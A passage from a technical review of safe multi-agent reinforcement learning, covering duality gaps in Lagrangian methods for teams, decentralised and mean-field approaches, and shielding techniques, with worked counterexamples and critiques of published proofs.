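Raising both multipliers by 1 adds 2 and subtracts only 1/4, so D is lowest when both multipliers are zero, where it equals 2. The duality gap is 2 − 5/4 = 3/4.

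The algorithm never finds a safe policy. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and both robots start by always going to bay A. Bay B gets no service and falls short by 1/8, so λ_B rises to 0.0125, while λ_A stays at zero. Both robots now switch to bay B. Bay A then gets no service and bay B gets far more than it needs, so λ_A rises to 0.0125 and λ_B drops back to zero. The robots return to bay A, and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues observed this alternation in a simulation and proved that, when the algorithm solves each step exactly, every policy it produces is infeasible.

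| How the robots choose | Reward | Service to A | Service to B | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Both always choose B | 2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| Each independently chooses A with probability 3/4 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.125 | yes |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Both follow one shared fair coin | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |

If the robots coordinate with a shared coin flip, they achieve the full dual value of 2, and both bays get eight times the service they need. Averaging over the algorithm's rounds gives the same totals, but the robots cannot achieve them by each averaging its own policies, because they would then be flipping two separate fair coins, which achieves a value of only 1.

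The example is limited because it restricts the robots to policies that depend only on the current state. If both robots go to bay A at the first step and to bay B at every later step, they also earn 2. The first step counts for 1 and all later steps together count for 1, so each bay receives service of 1. The robots can follow this schedule without a coin if they can both read the same clock.

### A gap in a single decision

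A clock cannot help in the counterexample by Alatur and colleagues, because the game ends after one decision. Each of two agents chooses action 1 or action 2, and they share a reward:

| | Second agent chooses 1 | Second agent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 1 | 3 | 2 |
| First agent chooses 2 | 2 | 4 |

The cost is 1 if both agents choose action 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may not exceed 1/2. If the agents independently choose action 2 with probabilities *x* and *y*, the expected reward is 3 − *x* − *y* + 3*xy* and the constraint becomes *xy* ≤ 1/2. The best independent policies have *x* = *y* = √(1/2), or about 0.71, and an expected reward of about 3.09.

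With a multiplier λ on the cost, the best joint choice is either action 1 for both agents, which gives 3 + λ/2 including the limit term, or action 2 for both, which gives 4 − λ/2. The larger of these values is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5, so the gap is about 0.41. The first policy is safe but has a reward of only 3, and the second has twice the permitted cost. If the agents chose between the two policies with a shared fair coin, their expected reward would be 3.5 and their expected cost would be exactly the permitted 1/2.

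The guarantee fails because the curve of best reward against cost limit falls below a straight line between two of its points. Independent agents can earn at most 3 with a limit of 0 and 4 with a limit of 1. The line between these points passes through 3.5 at a limit of 1/2, but the agents can earn only 3.09 there. The single-agent proof rules out such a gap by blending policies.

Chen and colleagues explain why the dual value D equals the best value the team could achieve with shared randomness. For any fixed Lagrange multiplier, the best joint policy chooses one fixed joint action in each state. Requiring the agents to act independently therefore doesn't lower the value, and D is the same as for a single agent controlling the whole team. That single agent has no duality gap. The team's gap is therefore the value it loses because its members cannot coordinate their random choices, and it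 is positive exactly when no optimal joint policy is a product policy, in which each agent randomises independently.

By this test, the two-vehicle crossing has no gap:

| Problem | Best independent policies | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at the crossing | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Two robots and two bays | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| One-shot game | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.41 |

Even with a shared signal, the vehicles could earn at most 1.1, which the independent pair (1, 0.1) already achieves. A non-convex feasible set therefore makes a gap possible but does not guarantee one.

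A zero duality gap also doesn't make the method safe for independent vehicles. Both vehicles enter whenever the Lagrange multiplier is below 1, but only one enters when it is above 1, and it could be either. In the long run both enter in 10 per cent of rounds, which keeps the average collision probability at the limit. But if each enters alone in half of the remaining rounds and then adopts its average entry rate as its policy, they end up at the midpoint between (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1), which is unsafe.

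### What the Lagrangian method can still promise

Chen and colleagues analyse a version of the method that, in each of *T* rounds, finds the best team policy for the current Lagrange multipliers and then updates the multipliers. It outputs the policy from one round chosen at random. They state that the expected reward falls short of that of the best safe product policy by at most a term of order 1/√T. The expected violation, with each limit weighted by the largest multiplier the algorithm allows for it, is at most another term of order 1/√T plus 2Δ, where Δ is the duality gap and does not shrink with more rounds.

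The bound on reward is less reassuring than it sounds. In the two-bay example, the method earns 2 in every round, which is more than the best safe policy earns, but only because all its policies are unsafe.

The bound on violations fails even in that example. Separate fair coins leave a slack of 3/8 on each limit, so the theorem caps each multiplier at about 14.7. The weighted bound of 2Δ = 1.5 then permits a total violation of about 0.10 in the long run, but the algorithm violates one of the limits by 0.125 in every round. The error is in a step that compares the algorithm's multipliers with a benchmark multiplier. The calculation requires the same benchmark in all rounds, but the proof chooses a new one for each round, depending on which limits that round's policy breaks. With a fixed benchmark, the argument bounds only the violation of the average over all rounds, in which extra service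 in one round makes up for missing service in another. Independent agents may have no policy that matches this average.

### A method without prices

Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm without Lagrange multipliers, which extends a single-agent method called CRPO. In each round, the agents estimate the safety totals in random order. If they find one that misses its limit by more than a set tolerance, they all adjust their policies to improve it. Otherwise, they adjust them to increase the reward. Each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by exp(αQ), where α is a step size and Q is the expected total that follows from the action, given the other agents' current policies. The agents' policies remain independent throughout.

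This avoids the duality gap but introduces a different error. Improving each agent's policy separately works well only if the effect of a joint action is close to the sum of the agents' individual effects. The advantage gap ζ is the largest difference between the two over all states, joint actions and policies. With *M* agents, the reward shortfall and the violations are both of order

√(M / (T(1 − γ)⁵)) + ζ / (1 − γ)²,

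where ζ refers to the reward in one case and to the safety totals in the other.

This bound works poorly for collisions. If both vehicles at the crossing normally wait, either can enter alone without a collision, so each vehicle's individual effect on the cost is zero. If both enter, the cost is 1. The advantage gap is then 1, which is also the highest possible collision probability, so the bound gives no useful protection. When costs add up across agents, ζ is zero for the safety totals, and the guarantee is as good as for a single agent.

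The algorithm can reach a safe policy much sooner than its bound guarantees. Chen and colleagues prove that it solves the two-bay problem, given a small step size, a tolerance that slightly tightens the limits, and a suitable starting point. With α = 0.001, the theorem guarantees a safe policy within 0.014 of (1/4, 1/4) after about 51,000 rounds. In their simulations, the policies were already safe after 2,500 rounds.

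They also construct a problem in which the Lagrangian method does better. Meetings at either bay now count towards a single safety total, which must be at least 1.8, but only meetings at bay A earn a reward. The best policy is for both robots to always go to A, and the Lagrangian method finds it in one round. The algorithm without Lagrange multipliers fails if *p* + *q* = 1 at the start. For example, if the first robot usually goes to A and the second usually goes to B, each moves towards the other's usual choice. They end up at 50–50, where neither can increase the number of meetings by changing alone, and the safety total never exceeds 1.

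The Lagrangian method's failure is the more serious of the two, because it fails at the two bays wherever it starts, whereas the other algorithm gets stuck only if *p* + *q* is exactly 1. If the sum is slightly higher, the robots move towards the best policy, and if it is slightly lower, they become safe but almost always meet at B, where they earn about 0.006 out of a possible 2.

### Sharing a coin

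The most direct remedy is to let the agents randomise together. For a team with one reward, this restores the linear program and closes the gap, although the program still has to cover every joint action. The setup can be simple. During centralised training, a designer could give every agent the same list of policies and the same random seed, so that the agents could later draw matching policies without communicating.

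How often a team tosses its coin affects whether it stays near the cost limit over many games. In the one-shot game, a team that tosses before every game has an average cost of 1/2, which is the limit. A team that tosses once and keeps the result has the same expected cost before the toss, but it has an even chance of always playing the unsafe policy, at twice the limit.

Agents with separate goals also need a reason to follow the coin flip. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action and tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) combined such a referee with Lagrange multipliers. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the method by Chen, Ma and Zhou also adjusts multipliers and returns a mixture of the policies from all its rounds. These results are consistent with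 the counterexamples because a referee can supply the shared randomness that independent agents lack.

Some of these problems remain hard even when players can correlate their actions. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) shows how to convert a polymatrix game, in which players interact in pairs, into a constrained game with twice as many players. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey their instructions before hearing them. Such an equilibrium of the constrained game yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. An efficient general method for the constrained problem would therefore also compute these approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

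Even without safety limits, equilibria are hard to compute when policies depend only on the current state. According to *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026), finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in such policies is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. This holds even if only one player's actions affect how the state changes. The paper concludes that a proof based on duality alone is unlikely to exist for these equilibria.

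### Results that seem to disagree

Several papers report that Lagrangian methods work with more than one agent. Whether these results conflict with the counterexamples depends on how the agents are allowed to randomise and what kind of constraint they share.

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, claim a zero duality gap for teams in which each agent sees only part of the state. The example with the two bays does not contradict this claim, because the agents may use everything they have observed so far and can therefore follow a common clock. But the agents must randomise independently. The one-shot game fits the model as a problem in which nothing after the first step matters, and its duality gap of 0.41 contradicts the theorem.

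In the proof, each agent independently draws a complete policy at random before it starts. The proof then applies a minimax theorem, which requires that the set of mixtures be convex and that the average of two mixtures never have a lower objective value than both of them. There are two ways to average "both choose action 1" with "both choose action 2", and each violates one of these conditions. Averaging the joint draws gives a shared coin flip, which independent draws cannot produce, so the set is not convex. Averaging each agent's draw separately gives two independent coin flips, which are in the set, but at λ = 1 their Lagrangian value is 3.0, below the 3.5 of both policies being averaged. The argument would work if the team could make one shared draw at the start.

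A later paper by the same two researchers, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), bases a learning method with centralised training and neural networks on the theorem. The method may still perform well, but the theorem cannot guarantee that it finds the best safe policy unless the agents share a source of randomness.

Feng and colleagues claim that the duality gap is zero for potential games in which agents share a constraint and choose independently. The one-shot game meets their Slater condition, since either agent can reduce the cost to zero by choosing action 1, but it still has a gap. Their proof assumes that the set of possible distributions over states and actions is convex, which is true for correlated policies but not for independent ones.

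Their convergence proof relies on a weaker result than this theorem, because it uses duality only for one agent's best response while the others' policies stay fixed, which is an ordinary CMDP. But it makes the same error as the proof by Chen and colleagues, choosing a new benchmark price for every round, and the one-shot game again shows this error. Suppose the algorithm always picks the equilibrium with the highest value at the current price. Once the price reaches 1, the agents exceed the limit by 1/2 in every second round. The expected violation therefore approaches 1/4, but the theorem implies that it should approach zero.

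Many equilibrium methods rely on a zero gap for each agent separately, which is a weaker property than a zero gap for the team. Even this weaker property can be hard to guarantee. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) assumes it, and treats the condition that would ensure it, which Feng and colleagues use, as too strong for interacting robots.

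Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the conflict by using a game in which two players with directly opposed goals each control their own state. The shared limit applies to the sum of two terms, each of which depends on only one player's states and actions. The set of feasible pairs of occupancy measures is therefore convex, even though the players act independently.

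The reward in this game still contains a product of the two players' occupancy measures, but this causes no difficulty because one player maximises it while the other minimises it. Each player faces a linear problem when the other's policy is fixed, as minimax theorems require. In a team, both agents would maximise the same product, so the problem would no longer have this form. Ding and colleagues prove that total regret and total violation both grow as √*T* over *T* episodes, so the averages per episode shrink towards zero. Their measure of violation sums over the episodes before checking the limit, so a cautious episode can offset an unsafe one. The result does not cover collisions, because a collision cost is not a sum of separate terms.

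### Working with the gap

Some later methods assume that a gap exists. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) keeps the Lagrangian approach and analyses how far from the best value the algorithm can settle. Part of this distance comes from approximating policies with networks, and this error can grow with the number of agents. If each of ten agents' networks can approximate any policy for that agent to within 0.01, the error bound for the joint policy is 0.1.

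*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) looks for a constrained Nash equilibrium instead of the best joint policy. It covers limits that are well behaved in each player's own strategy, even if the joint feasible set is not convex. The collision limit qualifies, because pq is linear in *p* when *q* is fixed. For games with a potential function, the paper analyses a gradient method that ends at a feasible point and takes the price directly from the remaining slack:

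price × slack = ε/2,

where ε is the most that any player could still gain by a safe change of strategy. With ε = 0.02 and a slack of 0.01, the price is 1. The method thus needs no zero duality gap, but it does not promise the best equilibrium.

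## Partial information and large teams

An agent often sees only its own surroundings, while a safety limit may cover the whole team. Suppose ten pairs of vehicles meet at ten separate crossings, and the collision probability averaged over the crossings must not exceed 0.10. The first pair finds that its collision probability is 0.05. If every other pair collides with probability 0.10, the average is 0.095 and the team complies. If the others collide with probability 0.11, the average is 0.104 and the team breaks the limit. The first pair sees the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell from that data whether the team is safe.

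A central critic that receives information from all agents avoids this problem but has to evaluate joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and twenty have about 95 trillion. A neural network can generalise across joint actions instead of storing a separate value for each, but it sees only a few of them in training and can easily miss rare dangers. If only one joint action causes an accident, ten agents that explore uniformly at random will try it about once in 9.8 million steps.

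Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most safe MARL methods rely on a central value function and a global state. This restricts them to small teams with good communication and plenty of computing power.

### The complexity of decentralised control

The standard model of a team with partial information is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The agents share a reward, but each must choose its actions using only its own observations so far. Suppose an agent acts five times, has two actions, and receives one of two observations between actions. It needs a choice for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible observation histories, so it has 2³¹ deterministic policies, or about 2.1 billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

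In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete over a finite number of steps, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The result means that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, whereas a single agent that sees the full state can find its best policy in polynomial time.

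The theorem is about deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward. If the reward is the negative of a cost, this means deciding whether any joint policy keeps the expected cost under a given limit. In the worst case, then, finding out whether a safe policy exists is as hard as finding the best policy without a limit. A team without a cost limit doesn't have to solve this problem before it starts, because it can start from any policy.

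This is a worst-case result, so a particular warehouse or road junction may not be hard. At the crossing, for example, waiting is obviously safe. Finding a nearly optimal policy is still hard in the worst case, as Rabinovich, Goldman and Zilberstein showed in 2003, but practical learning methods usually guarantee less than near-optimality. They look for a local optimum, or they exploit structure that the general model lacks, such as weak links between distant agents. Agents that can share every observation immediately and without penalty can also act as a single agent with partial information, which is still a hard problem but probably a much easier one.

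### Ignoring distant agents

In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train agents that each communicate only with others within κ links in a network. In a line of ten agents with κ = 1, each agent communicates with at most two others.

Every agent has its own reward, safety limit and Lagrange multiplier. To work out how its policy affects the team, an agent would ideally add up, over every agent *j*,

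Qⱼ(s, a) − μⱼ Cⱼ(s, a),

where Qⱼ is agent *j*'s expected future reward, Cⱼ its expected future cost and μⱼ its multiplier. Both expectations depend on the states and actions of the whole team. Ying and colleagues truncate this calculation. An agent adds up the terms only for agents within κ links, and each term takes account only of states and actions within κ links of agent *j*. The policies also depend only on nearby states. In each round of training, neighbours exchange their states, actions, multipliers and estimated values.

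Truncation works if influence fades quickly with distance. Let Mᵢⱼ be the largest change that agent *j*'s state and action can make to the probabilities of agent *i*'s next state, added up over all possible next states. Ying and colleagues assume that for every agent *i*

Σ e^(ω d(i, j)) Mᵢⱼ ≤ χ, with χ < 2/γ,

where the sum runs over all agents *j*, d(i, j) is the number of links between the two agents, and ω is positive. The error in each agent's policy gradient is then at most proportional to e^(−ωκ). With ω = 0.7, each extra link roughly halves this bound.

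The assumption is strict because the sum includes an agent's influence on itself. An agent that fully controls its own next state has Mᵢᵢ = 2, the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the total must stay below about 2.02, which leaves about 0.02 for the influence of all other agents. One of the paper's tests, with ten agents in a line, breaks this condition. An agent in the middle can determine its own next state, and its neighbour's state can change one of the probabilities from 0.8 to 1, which adds at least 0.4 to the sum. Truncation still worked in that test. Results were similar for κ = 1, 2 and 5, while agents that could not communicate broke their limits more during training. The assumption is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small error.

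The theorem guarantees that at least one round of training comes close to a stationary point, apart from an error that shrinks exponentially as κ grows. At such a point the limits hold and no small policy change improves the Lagrangian, but a much better safe policy may exist elsewhere. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a stronger guarantee for teams without safety limits, bounding how much reward they lose by using truncated policies instead of the best centralised policy.

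Ying and colleagues compared their method with MAPPO-Lagrangian on two tasks. In one, ten pistons move a ball and must not spend too much time in high positions. In the other, 25 wireless devices share 16 access points and must limit how often they transmit. Violation is the amount by which the agents exceeded their limits, not an accident rate.

| Method | Pistons: reward | Pistons: violation | Wireless: reward | Wireless: violation |
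|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated method | 51.8 | 0.05 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, global information | 50.6 | 0.07 | 3.35 | 0.40 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, local information and rewards summed over neighbours | 48.2 | 0.22 | 3.11 | 1.19 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, local information and own reward | 41.1 | 0.09 | 3.15 | 1.58 |

The truncated method matched the reward of the version with global information and violated the limits less. MAPPO-Lagrangian did much worse with only local information, which suggests that agents need to exchange more than observations. They can use their neighbours' multipliers and value estimates to decide when to hold back so that others benefit. In a separate wireless test that required predictable behaviour, some devices stopped transmitting so that others could use an access point without interference. This resembles the pair (1, 0.1) at the crossing, where one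 vehicle almost always waits.

Zhang and colleagues apply truncation to trust-region updates. They bound the error caused by ignoring distant agents and combine this bound with the usual trust-region bound to define each agent's local objective. Under decay assumptions, the method guarantees higher reward and satisfied constraints, which is stronger than a guarantee of reaching a stationary point. They tested the method on simulated robots in which different agents control different parts. Kushwaha and colleagues take the results as evidence that safe MARL does not always need strict centralisation.

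### Treating a large team as a population

If the agents are interchangeable, it may be enough to know how many are in each state. A hundred vehicles that are each either moving or stationary have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but the number of moving vehicles can take only 101 values.

*Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) applies this idea to teams with a limit on average cost. Each agent's reward, cost and next state depend on its own state and action and on the shares of the team in each state and taking each action. In an infinitely large team, individual random choices average out, so these shares change predictably. The designer can therefore solve the problem for one representative agent, whose state includes the shares. All the real agents use the resulting policy, which requires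 each to know its own state and the current share of the team in every state. Somebody therefore has to count the agents in each state and broadcast the result.

A finite team does not behave exactly like an infinite one. With *N* agents, |X| states and |U| actions per agent, the difference in expected reward or cost is of the order of

(√|X| + √|U|) / √N.

Halving the error takes four times as many agents. With ten states and two actions, the error is 0.46 for 100 agents and 0.046 for 10,000, ignoring constant factors. To keep the real team safe, Mondal and colleagues tighten the limit for the infinite team by the largest possible error in cost.

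The bound holds only if agents affect one another weakly. The difference between the real and infinite teams can grow by a factor of S_P at each step, and discounting must outweigh this growth, so S_P times the discount factor γ must be below 1. With γ = 0.9, S_P must be below 1.11. The paper's experiment, in which firms invest to improve their products, does not meet this condition. A firm's chance of improving depends so strongly on the average quality that S_P is at least 2.7.

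Under the stated conditions, the tightened limit keeps the real team safe. But the claim that the team's reward also approaches the best possible as *N* grows is wrong in general. The proof uses a step from the zero-duality-gap theorem for single agents, which does not extend to agents that choose independently.

For example, suppose each vehicle in a large fleet chooses once whether to drive fast or slowly. If a share *x* drives fast, the average reward is *x*. The average cost is 0.1x + x(1 − x), where the second term reflects the danger of mixed speeds, and the limit is 0.10. The fleet is safe if at most 10 per cent drive fast or if everyone does. Tightening the limit by any amount makes it impossible for everyone to drive fast within the limit. The mean-field method therefore earns about 0.1 when it could safely earn 1, however large the fleet is.

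In the experiment with firms, each investment cost 1 and the discounted total could not exceed 5, half of what a firm would spend by investing at every step. Costs stayed below the limit, and the infinite-team prediction became more accurate as the number of firms grew. Each firm's cost depended only on its own choice, so the experiment did not test dangers such as collisions. The proved sample requirement for learning grows as the inverse sixth power of the error, so a team ten times as large needs about a thousand times as many samples to reach the smaller error that its size allows.

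### Agreeing on a price without a central controller

The Lagrangian method needs one shared multiplier for a limit on the team's average cost, but without a central controller no agent knows that average. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier. At every step it averages its copy with those of its neighbours and then adds

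β (Gₙ − b),

where Gₙ is the agent's estimate of its own average cost, *b* is the limit and β is a step size.

If two agents have costs of 0.8 and 0.4, the limit is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the first agent raises its copy by 0.03 and the second lowers its copy by 0.01. The average copy rises by 0.01, the same amount a central controller would add based on the team's average cost of 0.6. Repeated averaging keeps the copies close, so the agents respond to a team-wide violation without revealing their individual costs.

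The agents also average their critics' weights with those of their neighbours. But each agent must observe the full state and everyone's actions, so the method removes the central controller without solving partial observation. The test was a market with ten states and five producers, each choosing among ten production levels, which gives a million combinations of state and joint action. Each producer's critic approximated the values of all these combinations with just 20 weights. The copies of the multiplier converged, and the team's cost settled near its limit.

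Agreement between the copies does not by itself show that the team is safe. The proof next treats the remaining differences between neighbours' copies as negligible, although these differences carry the information about the team's average cost. Its equilibrium condition therefore compares the limit with each agent's own cost, not the team's average. If the multiplier is positive, every agent's cost would have to equal the limit of 0.75, which is impossible in the test because one producer's cost is always zero.

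### Training with three agents and running with 96

Most neural networks accept inputs of a fixed size, so a policy trained for three agents cannot run in a team of twenty. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) presents SS-MARL, a method that avoids this problem with a graph network. Agents, obstacles and goals are the nodes of the graph, and links connect each agent to its goal and to whatever lies within its sensing or communication range.

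Each agent receives a message along every link, weights the messages by importance and adds them up. The result has the same length however many neighbours the agent has. Repeating this step brings in information from further away, and a memory network helps the agent account for what it cannot currently see. During training, the critics combine information from all the agents. The agents update their policies in sequence, as in MACPO. If an agent breaks several limits at once, its next update reduces a weighted sum of the costs, with the largest weight on the worst violation.

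In the main tests, agents had to reach their goals while avoiding collisions, with a limit of one expected collision per agent per 100-step episode. The next table shows the average cost per episode and the percentage of episodes in which every agent reached its goal. The costs appear to be team totals, since Du and colleagues report that SS-MARL met the limit with nine agents.

| Method | 3 agents: cost | 3 agents: success | 6 agents: cost | 6 agents: success | 9 agents: cost | 9 agents: success |
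|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 2.1 | 100% | 4.1 | 93% | 7.0 | 3% |
| InforMARL, graph network with a collision penalty | 3.9 | 98% | 11.7 | 52% | 14.0 | 0% |
| MACPO with memory | 7.7 | 87% | 23.5 | 0% | 38.2 | 0% |

SS-MARL had the lowest costs at every size, even though MACPO had access to global information. But it almost never got all the agents to their goals when trained with nine of them. Training with three agents and transferring the policy to a larger team worked far better. The transferred policy succeeded in more than 90 per cent of episodes with 96 agents, though these episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 100, which explains some of the difference.

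The transferred policy caused fewer than five collisions per agent per episode with 96 agents. The rate allowed in training would permit only two in 200 steps, so the larger team may have exceeded the limit. The space also grew with the team, so each agent's immediate surroundings were probably about as crowded as in training. The tests are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if more robots were added to the same warehouse. Two hardware demonstrations, with three and six miniature vehicles, had no collisions, but a motion-capture system supplied the vehicles' positions.

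SS-MARL's safety proof relies on MACPO's cost bound, which leaves out the effect of other agents' policy changes. The proof also assumes that every agent's policy can depend on the full state, but the agents see only part of it. SS-MARL's implementation makes the same kinds of approximation as MACPO's.

### When a safe average hides a member in danger

A team's average cost can stay within a limit while one member is in serious danger. At the ten crossings, an average collision probability of 0.10 allows one pair to collide every time if the other nine never do. In general, if costs cannot be negative, at most 1/*k* of the members can have a cost of at least *k* times the limit. In a team of 1,000, an average limit of 0.01 therefore still allows ten members to be certain to crash.

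The market test of the distributed primal-dual method limits only the average cost of its five producers, so one producer's cost can exceed the limit. The producers' costs are the market price multiplied by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. At a price of 3.75, the average cost is at the limit of 0.75, but the third producer's cost is 1.875, two and a half times the limit. The mean-field method also limits only the average. Although all its agents follow the same policy, those that start in a dangerous state can face a much higher risk than the others.

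Ying and colleagues give each agent its own limit, which they describe as stricter and easier to interpret than a limit on the average. Individual limits protect each agent, but each one requires a separate multiplier, which must be known to the agents whose actions affect the protected agent. Truncation passes the multiplier only to agents within κ links, so a distant agent that poses a danger may never receive it. SS-MARL also sets individual limits, but its results with 96 agents are averages, which could hide one robot that collides far more often than the rest.

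Even an individual limit applies only to the expected cost, so a single run can exceed it. Some researchers therefore reject limits on expected cost for robots. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, by Zhang, So and colleagues, defines safety as zero constraint violation.

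## Preventing every violation: shields and barrier functions

Methods that aim for no violations at all usually restrict the agents' actions directly instead of relying on a near-zero limit on expected cost. At the crossing, the limit of 0.10 permits one crash in ten encounters. A designer could lower it to one in a billion, but agents that learn by trial and error could hardly tell whether they met it.

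### Learning from rare accidents

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyzes the statistics for a car that learns to overtake. Without an accident, the car's total reward lies between −1 and 1. An accident has probability *p* and a reward of −*r*, so accidents lower the expected reward by *pr*. If *pr* is small, the car may earn more by driving recklessly and overtaking more often. To reduce *p* to one in a billion, *r* must be much larger than a billion. The variance of the reward is then about *pr*², or 10¹¹ when *r* = 10¹⁰, and the car needs about 100 billion episodes to estimate the average reward of a single policy to within 1.

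The Lagrangian method has the same problem because it must estimate *p* to adjust its multiplier, and measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10 per cent also takes about 100 billion episodes. In a larger team, each pair of agents has to be safer because there are more pairs. Twenty robots form 190 pairs, so if each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of colliding during a shift, the chance of a collision somewhere in the team is about one in 5,000.

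Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore split the driving policy in two. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position in the lane and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep a distance. A planner that does not learn turns the Desires into a path for the next second. It considers only paths that stay on the road and keep clear of the other vehicles' predicted paths, so a high reward cannot make it break these rules.

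This split ensures safety only if the predictions are right, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it always does. If another driver swerves, a path that kept clear of the predicted one may still end in a crash. The researchers tried the method on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many have to cross over. The learned part first imitated human drivers and then trained in a simulator, where one group of cars learned while another stayed fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The researchers give no collision counts, and they call the test a demonstration because it used proprietary software and data.

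### Shields that check joint actions

A shield relies on a worst-case calculation. The designer writes a safety rule and builds a coarse model of the parts of the environment relevant to it. A program then finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever happens. It starts with every state that is not unsafe and deletes those in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The shield then blocks any action that could take the agent out of the remaining set.

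Suppose a vehicle can change its speed by one cell per step before each move. At speed 3 with one free cell ahead, it must move at least two cells, so the program deletes this state in the first pass. With two free cells, the vehicle can brake to speed 2 and move two cells, but it then has no free cells left and must move at least one more. The program deletes that later state in the first pass and the original state in the second. With three free cells, the vehicle can stop in time, so the program keeps the state.

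*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended this method from one agent to teams. Its central shield receives the joint state and joint action. If the action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalizes the agents it overrules. For example, if one robot stays in its cell while its neighbour tries to move there, the shield makes the neighbour stay too.

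They also tested penalties without a shield, on four maps where two robots had to reach their targets. When the robots learned independently, raising the collision penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two of the maps the robots gave up on reaching their targets.

The work of building a central shield grows exponentially with the number of robots. On these maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two robots. Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks with a shield for each. A robot can cross from one block to the next only if both shields allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. The designer draws the blocks by hand and must supply a default action that is always safe. For a wheeled robot this can be staying put, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do.

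The next table shows average results for two robots after 1,000 training episodes. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions.

| Map | No shield: collisions | No shield: reward | Central shield: reward | Factored shields: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

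The central shield raised the reward on three maps, possibly because unsafe actions had been disrupting learning. On the MIT map, the reward with factored shields was only about half that with the central one. Robots can lose time when they switch between shields.

Factored shields also prevented every collision among four simulated agents in an open space over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another. The shielded agents earned less reward than the unshielded ones in the second layout. A proof supports the collision result, but it assumes that the coarse model correctly identifies the dangerous moves. Garg and colleagues add that a coarse model can make a shield needlessly cautious.

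Other shields look ahead from the current state instead of computing every safe state in advance. Before allowing an action, the shield checks whether a backup policy, such as braking, could still bring the agents to safety. In the multi-agent version that Garg and colleagues describe, only the endangered agents have to switch to the backup, but a central computer must make the check.

### Shields that rely on promises

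If each agent has its own shield and cannot see what the others are about to do, every combination of permitted actions must be safe. At the crossing, banning collisions requires *pq* = 0, so in any state one vehicle must always wait. If neither shield can assume anything about the other vehicle, both vehicles must wait.

In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis showed how to divide a central shield among agents that do not communicate. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts in each situation from one joint action known to be safe. It then adds actions to each agent's permitted list, provided that every combination stays safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state from its own observations. If it starts from "both wait" and allows the first vehicle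 to enter, it cannot also allow the second to enter in that situation. The shield therefore fixes which vehicle may enter before the agents can learn which choice earns more reward.

Melcer and colleagues followed this with a paper on partially observable environments in 2024 and one on learned shields in 2025. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers agents that see only part of the state.

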